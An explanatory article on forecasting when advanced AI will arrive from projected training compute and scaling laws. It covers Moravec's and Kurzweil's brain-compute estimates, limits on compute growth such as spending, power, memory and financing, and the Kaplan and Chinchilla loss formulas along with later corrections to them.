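# Forecasting AI Takeoff from Compute and Scaling Laws, and What the Method Leaves Out

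## The forecast in outline: from computing power to a date

Compute-based forecasting is a method of estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. A forecaster projects how much computing power AI developers will have in each future year, estimates how much a system of that ability would need, and finds the year when the first amount exceeds the second. The method goes back to the 1970s, when the roboticist Hans Moravec began comparing computers with brains. Modern versions use measurements of how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power. Critics mostly accept these measurements but object that they don't yield a date without further assumptions.

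### Timelines, takeoff and the target

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly automating cognitive work to doing all of it and more, and a shorter period means a faster takeoff. Timelines and takeoff speeds can vary independently. One forecaster may expect human-level AI in 2045 after a six-month takeoff, while another may expect it in 2032 after a ten-year takeoff.

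Forecasters also differ over what they are forecasting. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Transformative AI, a term that Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy defined in 2016, means AI whose effect on the world is as large as that of the industrial revolution. That effect depends on people using the AI, so a laboratory could have AGI for some time before the world saw transformative AI. The forecast date depends heavily on the target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

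### The quantities involved

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as a single multiplication. Forecasters measure computing work in FLOP. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to train a model, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, which early forecasts compared, while modern forecasts compare total FLOP.

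The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text or other data, typically by guessing the next fragment of a document over and over. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well, such as reaching the right answer to a mathematics problem.

Loss is a model's average prediction error on data held out from training, and lower is better. For a language model, the error is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. A model that gave the correct next word a probability of 1/2 scores 0.69 on that word, and a model that gave it a probability of 1/100 scores 4.6.

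Developers also find better methods and better data, so a model can reach the same ability with less compute. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress. They account for it by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. If methods have become ten times as efficient, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP counts as 10<sup>27</sup>.

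### Matching the brain: Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec came to the subject through robot vision. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. He concluded that AI needed vastly more computing power. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought that existing computers were good enough and that AI needed only a handful of theoretical breakthroughs.

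Moravec's 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* estimates the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, the part of the nervous system he could best compare with his own programs. A thin layer of circuitry in the retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second in each. A well-written program needs at least 100 computer instructions for each detection, which makes a billion instructions a second for the retina. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer, so its estimate comes to roughly 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) instructions a second.

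Moravec then derived a date from the falling price of computing. He estimated that a typical personal computer of 1999 was a million times too weak, a gap of about twenty doublings. He allowed thirty or forty years to close it, which matches the doubling rates he gave for the 1980s and earlier decades. At the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s, it would have taken only twenty years. He expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. In his earlier book *Mind Children* (1988), he had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of by weight. That gave 10 trillion operations a second, which a $10,000 computer would reach by about 2020 or 2030.

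The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the brain at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he doubled his estimate for the brain, moved the hardware date to about 2020, and expected engineers to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. The book also predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. It puts the "Singularity", his name for the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life, in 2045. AI Impacts reconstructed this argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

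Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of the brain's computing power was a hundred times Moravec's 1999 estimate, yet their forecast dates are not far apart. If available computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold difference between estimates shifts the date by less than seven years.

### The modern argument, link by link

Present-day forecasters rarely go straight from a brain to a date. They split the problem into parts and estimate each one, a technique that the textbook chapter *Forecasting* presents under the name of decomposition. Put in order, the parts form a chain:

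1. The compute available for training keeps growing.
2. More compute lowers a model's loss.
3. Lower loss brings greater ability.
4. A certain level of effective compute, the compute threshold, is enough for AGI.
5. AI then speeds up its own development.

To calculate a date, let C be the training compute of today's largest model, T the threshold (in effective compute, with today's methods as the base) and g the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Effective compute then reaches the threshold after log(T/C) / log(g) years. Bengio and colleagues put the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year and the gain in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold. If the efficiency gain is threefold, g = 15. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, it would take 3.4 years to reach a threshold of 10<sup>30</sup> and 6.8 years to reach one of 10<sup>34</sup>. Both thresholds are arbitrary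 and serve only to illustrate the calculation. If physical compute stopped growing and only methods improved, reaching the lower threshold would take 8.4 years. Loss and ability enter the formula only through T, since they are the reason for thinking that any amount of compute corresponds to AGI.

Compute growth is the best measured part of the chain, but the main uncertainty is whether people will keep paying for the machines and be able to build and power them, which past growth can't settle. Fivefold growth a year would give the largest models roughly 3,000 times today's compute by 2030. The headline projection of Bengio and colleagues, which allows for limits in energy, chips and data, is 125-fold, or two years less growth at that rate. Growth has stalled before. Between 1960 and 1990 computing became steadily cheaper, but AI programs still ran at about a million instructions a second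 because research budgets shrank as fast as prices did. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, traced the decline from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a new slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI would manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. This estimate assumes that algorithmic progress depends on spending on compute, so a slowdown would delay AI both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. The delay would be shorter if methods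 can improve without that spending, or if AI improves them.

The step from compute to loss rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss to compute, model size and data. They have held over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A forecaster has to assume that they will hold at sizes nobody has yet tried, and that there will be enough good data to train the larger models. The classic scaling laws also describe only pretraining, which is just part of what developers now use their compute for. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements come increasingly from later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

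The forecaster must also assume that loss, the model's prediction error, tracks the abilities that matter. On average it has, but particular abilities have improved less steadily. For example, models improved abruptly at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Sarma and colleagues consider it unclear how measurable quantities such as loss relate to general intelligence, the real target.

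The threshold is the weakest part of the forecast, because there are no past AGIs from which to extrapolate it. The best-known source for an estimate is still the brain, as in the biological anchors report that the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues describe the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI as "assumed rather than demonstrated". Researchers also disagree about whether any amount of compute would produce AGI with present methods. The Turing Award laureate Yann LeCun argues that models trained to predict text lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan, and that more scale will not provide them. Others reply that the breadth of what models have learned so far suggests a general ability, which further scaling and modest improvements would extend.

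Moravec stated this premise explicitly and said what would count against it. He wrote in 1999 that if greater computer power does not lead to human-level ability, people will one day find specific skills that robots cannot master even with enough power to match the whole brain. This is a fair test, but it can only refute the premise after that hardware exists.

The last link turns the forecast into a loop. If AI does part of the work of AI research, algorithmic progress speeds up and g is no longer constant, which brings the crossing nearer and also shortens the takeoff. This assumes that research is limited by a shortage of skilled labour, which AI can provide. It may instead be limited by computing power for experiments, or by the time it takes to learn whether a new idea works. Sarma and colleagues cite a January 2026 report on a workshop whose participants broadly agreed that leading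 companies were already using their own systems to speed up research, but disagreed sharply about how far this could go.

### Two meanings of "necessary but not sufficient"

People on both sides of the argument say that compute is necessary but not sufficient. They may mean either of two things.

The phrase can be a claim about the world, that capable AI requires a great deal of compute but compute alone does not produce it. Kurzweil said this about processing power in his 2008 article and about hardware in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He accordingly expected the hardware around 2020 and the software in 2029. The nine-year gap comes from his separate expectation that increasingly detailed scans would let engineers copy the brain's methods, not from the price of computing.

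Both halves of the claim are open to dispute. McCarthy rejected "necessary", at least for any compute beyond what he already had. Moravec came close to rejecting "not sufficient". He saw increasingly powerful computers as a platform on which the algorithms would evolve, and Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. In an exchange published with the paper, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if progress depends on the median researcher's computer, we shouldn't fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the few who remain. His question shows how much a forecast based on hardware trends depends on assumptions about the people using the hardware.

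The phrase can also be a claim about forecasting, that a forecaster has to extrapolate compute but cannot get the date from that alone. This does not follow from the claim about the world. Fire needs oxygen, but nobody forecasts house fires by measuring the oxygen supply, because it hardly varies. Compute is worth a forecaster's attention because it is scarce, expensive and growing fast as well as necessary. It could also predict progress quite well even where it is not the cause, since the investors who pay for chips also pay for researchers and data.

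If some amount of compute is necessary for AGI, the year in which developers first have it is the earliest possible date. If that amount is sufficient, the same year is roughly the latest date. A forecaster who wants a central estimate needs both dates, or must add a delay on other grounds, as Kurzweil did. Even the earliest date could move earlier, because better methods reduce the physical compute a system needs.

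### The missing middle

Even a forecaster who accepts every step in the chain up to AGI can learn very little from extrapolating compute about how AI's effects will grow along the way. AI should have a negligible effect on the world far below the AGI threshold and a transformative one far above it. Between those points, a smooth rise in effective compute is compatible with decades of growing usefulness, and also with systems that remain minor tools until shortly before they can do everything. Hanson expected a slow takeoff, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, expected a fast one, and for years no measurement of computing power could have settled their disagreement.

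Moravec described the stages before human-level robots by comparing them to animals. He forecast that robots would have the mind of a lizard by 2010, at 5 billion instructions a second, then that of a mouse at 100 billion and a monkey at 5 trillion, with each generation doing more work than the last. This is a specific forecast of a gradual takeoff, but it assumes that machines will gain abilities in the same order as evolution produced them, which Moravec could not have learned from trends in computing prices.

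## Projecting how much computing power will be available

A forecaster can extend the past growth of training compute, or can split compute into factors and ask how long each one can keep growing. The second method takes more work, but it shows what would have to happen for the trend to continue. The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. An H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so 1,000 of them running for two months at 30% utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly 300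 times as much.

### Multiplying the factors

The number of chips depends on money, so it helps to project compute from spending and price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of frontier training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year and the price-performance of AI chips 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two implies that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch measures directly. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure covers only the years since 2023 and the compute figure goes back to 2020.

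The cost of a run already reflects its length, because using a chip for longer costs more. Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so the 3.5-fold annual growth is the product of 1.4 from longer runs and 2.5 from using more hardware at once. Utilisation adds little. It rose 1.1-fold a year in Epoch AI's estimates, which covered only 22 models, and it cannot exceed 100%.

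Modest differences in yearly growth become very large over a decade. In the table below, "half as fast" means spending takes two years to grow as much as it now grows in one. The last column is based on a training run that costs $1 billion today, an illustrative round figure.

| Growth in spending | Growth in compute, per year | Growth in compute, ten years | Cost of the run after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
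| As now (3.5× a year) | 5.2× | 15 million× | $276 trillion |
| Half as fast (1.87× a year) | 2.8× | 28,000× | $525 billion |
| None | 1.49× | 54× | $1 billion |

Halving the growth of spending divides the ten-year total by more than 500. The top row ends with a single training run that costs more than twice what the whole world now produces in a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow within the decade, unless AI first makes the world economy far larger, and the dispute is about when it will slow.

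The growth rate of price-performance is also uncertain. Epoch AI derived the 49% yearly gain by dividing the combined peak speed of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%, which would compound to between a 22-fold and a 159-fold gain over ten years. Price-performance grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who fitted the trend in mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had stalled. Laboratories that rent their chips may not benefit immediately from these gains. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of rented chips rose by about 30% in 2026, when supply was tight.

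Longer training runs will probably stop contributing soon. A developer planning a run of more than about nine months does better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027 on current trends, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Without the contribution from longer runs, the 5.2 falls to 3.7, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

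Future growth in training compute therefore depends mostly on spending, as past growth did. Training compute across AI has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that to bigger budgets. Growth at the frontier slowed once before, when training runs passed about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that it slowed because runs of that size needed large dedicated clusters, which took developers longer to assemble.

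### How fast compute is growing now

Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold), for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. The evidence for recent growth is weak because Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, and Anthropic has said that public estimates of the compute behind its recent Claude models were typically too high.

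Developers also don't always put their chips into one bigger training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of pretraining. Researchers who expect that growth to resume think it paused for two temporary reasons: companies ran out of chips, and they found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A projection of available compute is therefore an upper bound on the largest training run, which may be much smaller.

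Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100 equivalents. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100 equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running in data centres.

Epoch AI estimates that this capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes the surge after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also sees hints of further slowing, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives growth of 2.6-fold in a year.

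Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while if the leading laboratories take a growing share of it, as they have been doing. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

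That headroom won't last long. Two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world's stock triples, would hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than the chip industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. If spending levelled off, the stock of compute would still grow, because constant spending adds chips every year.

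### The limits in 2026

Money is the most important limit in the arithmetic above. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, planned nearly $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Part of that pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance, and even this record total buys too little compute to meet demand. In a June piece listed in its *AI data centers*, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to pay for growth with savings, borrowing or new shares.

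Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic to test whether lenders will finance AI compute. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it: $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Most of the debt is guaranteed. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom, which supplies them, will cover most losses on $30 billion of the loans, and Google gives similar support for the data centres. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the guaranteed chip debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid last. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

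The news outlet The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Building that much could take nearly $7 trillion. The two views concern different amounts of money. At Huang's price, the whole Anthropic programme comes to about one gigawatt. Its loans are good evidence that investors will pay for the next few gigawatts with a supplier's guarantee, but weak evidence that they will pay for the next hundred, since Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited sums.

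AI computing draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York State. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity, by Epoch AI's count, every seven. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have become about 1.4 times as efficient each year. The rest of its growth has to come from more power, 2.3 times as much each year. The largest sites are now approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and three more years of 2.3-fold growth would take the record to about 12 gigawatts.

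Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, so a site that already has a big grid connection is valuable. To deal with this delay, the Anthropic programme spreads its data centres over five sites where developers had already secured much of the power, permits and equipment. Using several sites helps a training run only if AI developers can train one model across them.

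The component that limits AI chip production changes over time. An AI chip needs a processor made on the most advanced production lines, high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, until the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity. Memory then became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix.

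Processors have been easier to get, because AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and personal computers. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output. If AI companies bought the rest of that output too, their supply would grow about eightfold, and any further increase would have to come from new factories or better designs.

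The last limit is construction time, which varies widely. A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, but xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus site in 122 days, and Epoch put the lead time for Meta's Hyperion at four to five years. Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, about 2.5 times the capacity of the largest known site in November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2. If the largest site's capacity doubled every seven months, it would grow fourfold over the same period, so staying on that trend would require a site larger than Hyperion.

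### Why each larger step takes longer

In 2025 Epoch AI combined these limits into a general argument that compute growth will slow. Its starting point is that investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn. A mistake at that scale would be ruinous, so they prefer to invest in steps of perhaps tenfold, wait for each new generation of models to reach customers, and then decide whether to go on. How fast compute grows then depends on the lead time, the wait between planning a project and deploying the model. Lead times get longer because each larger scale of investment runs into a slower constraint:

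| What the laboratory has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

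Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. It estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate at which it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. The delay applies to a laboratory's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two as laboratories moved chips from other uses into training.

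The weak point is the assumption that investors wait. They might not need to if benchmarks could predict what a model will earn. Governments could also shorten the waits with a crash programme, and robots might one day speed up construction. Epoch acknowledged that its estimate of the added delay might be too high by half, but still expected a slowdown.

The laboratories' spending has so far grown faster than was assumed in the argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put yearly growth in compute spending at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's lenders committed much of their money before its revenue took off. Manufacturers have also responded, with Broadcom's shipments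 of TPU computing power doubling between the second and third quarters of 2026.

This is evidence against the timing of the slowdown, but weaker evidence against its mechanism. Leading laboratories can grow quickly by taking a larger share of the chips, as they have been doing, while slower constraints limit the industry as a whole. The memory shortage fits the argument well, since customers with plenty of money are still waiting for production lines.

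### From slower compute to slower progress

A forecaster also needs to know what a slowdown would cost in ability. Whitfill and colleagues derive their estimate of the delay in time horizons from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of methods, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how methods improve, where E is the compute a laboratory uses for experiments and λ sets the benefit of extra experiments. Because β is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last, so a laboratory has to keep increasing E to sustain the same rate of progress.

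The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, slower compute growth therefore slows the growth of both A and C. Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this can happen only if F is a power law. The growth rate of time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would also halve time horizon growth.

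Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. A single slope relating the logarithm of compute to the logarithm of time horizon explained about 95% of the variation, once they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. With methods fixed, ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The curve flattened somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

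They then applied the result to OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute stays near its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is longer, seven years, because that level takes longer to reach even on the simple trend, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

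Some changes to the model have little effect on the estimate. With human staff added as a second input to discovery, halving compute growth cut growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the delays grew when the researchers used the flattening curve, with the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rising from two years to seven.

Two assumptions matter more. The first is the proportionality, which comes from the model's equations rather than an observed slowdown, because compute growth never slowed between 2019 and 2025. The second is the omission of AI labour, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up progress by improving its own algorithms while hardware stays fixed. The researchers acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such explosion.

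## Scaling laws: what more compute does to prediction error

After projecting how much compute developers will have, a forecaster needs to estimate how much that compute will improve models. For pretraining, researchers estimate this with scaling laws, which they fit to the losses of many small models and then extrapolate to a large one.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to make its prediction and another 4N to compute how each parameter should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text.

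*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the fitting into four stages. Researchers choose an architecture, a mix of data and the training settings for each size of model. They train the models, measure each one's loss on the same text, and use a program to search for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. To forecast a larger model's loss, they put its size and data into the fitted formula.

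Researchers usually build the formula from power laws. In these power laws, multiplying the input by ten reduces the output by the same percentage, however large the input is. The curve has no natural end, so a forecaster has to decide how far to trust it.

### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla

The first widely used scaling laws for language models came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When they divided compute well between model size and training data, loss fell in proportion to C<sup>−0.05</sup>, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. They saw no deviation from this trend, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

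"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also concluded that developers should spend extra compute mainly on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

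In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

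Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the schedule that sets how much the parameters are adjusted at each stage of training. Developers make large adjustments early and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and took the losses for shorter training from partway through, when the adjustments were still large. A model on a schedule of the right length would have reached a lower loss. Their parameter counts also mattered, because they left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. These make up much of a small model, and many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reproduces Kaplan's result from the Chinchilla formula by using small models and the same way of counting, which suggests that these choices account for much of the gap.

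Both teams' curves fitted their own data well, but the model sizes they recommend diverge as compute grows. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's team recommends a model about 155 times as large, while Hoffmann's recommends one about 32 times as large.

### A worked example

The Chinchilla formula has three terms:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, while a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

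Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If a developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly, N and D each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The loss becomes

L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. How much this improves the model's abilities is a separate question. Most of the loss in both cases is the floor, E, which no amount of compute removes, so extrapolations of the curve depend heavily on the value of E.

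### The corrected fit

The published value of E was probably wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data on 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. They fitted the same formula to these data and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

They traced the difference to two mistakes. The paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. This made the errors so small that the program stopped searching too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed.

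The early stop had also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% interval was roughly 50 times as wide, and the standard error on B was more than half of B.

The practical advice survived. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind had actually used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds the advice on model size robust. But the two sets of constants give very different long-range forecasts:

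| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10× | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100× | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000× | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

At 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the loss predicted from the published constants is below the corrected floor. The largest training runs have already passed that scale. This discrepancy matters to a forecaster estimating how much room for improvement remains, though a developer choosing a model size could ignore it.

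### Where the extrapolation breaks

Correct fitting doesn't remove the uncertainty about the floor. Over a limited range of model sizes, a low floor with slowly shrinking penalties looks almost the same as a higher floor with quickly shrinking ones, and the two curves separate only at larger scales. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured this uncertainty on four sets of training runs from earlier research. They applied the standard fitting method, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, the forecasts from these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

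If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 14-fold difference in compute moves a forecast date by about a year and a half, and a 146-fold difference moves it by about three years. Part of the spread arises because the standard program fails to find the best fit. Better software would narrow the spread, but not always by enough. In an artificial dataset, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold.

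Long extrapolations can still succeed. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a guide to a family of openly released models, cites a 2026 report by Held and the Marin Community titled *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. One success shows that a careful team can find a curve that extrapolates well, but a forecaster can't tell in advance which of several curves that fit the existing data equally well is the right one.

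A shortage of text limits how far more compute can reduce loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less text than they had available, so D in their formula means fresh text. With D fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the published constants give a loss of 1.85 for an infinitely large model, barely better than the 1.86 from a balanced tenfold increase in compute. A real model would do worse, because a model that is very large for its data starts to memorise the text and its loss on new text rises, an effect the formula leaves out.

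At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens and one of 10<sup>30</sup> needs about 1,800 trillion. People don't write new text nearly that fast. Developers can train on the same text several times, generate artificial text, or find methods that learn more from each token. In experiments with 200 million tokens, for example, researchers matched an ordinary training recipe with about a fifth of the data by combining repeated passes, stronger safeguards against memorising and groups of separately trained models. Such methods may push the data limit much further out, but a forecaster can't use a law fitted to fresh text to estimate how far.

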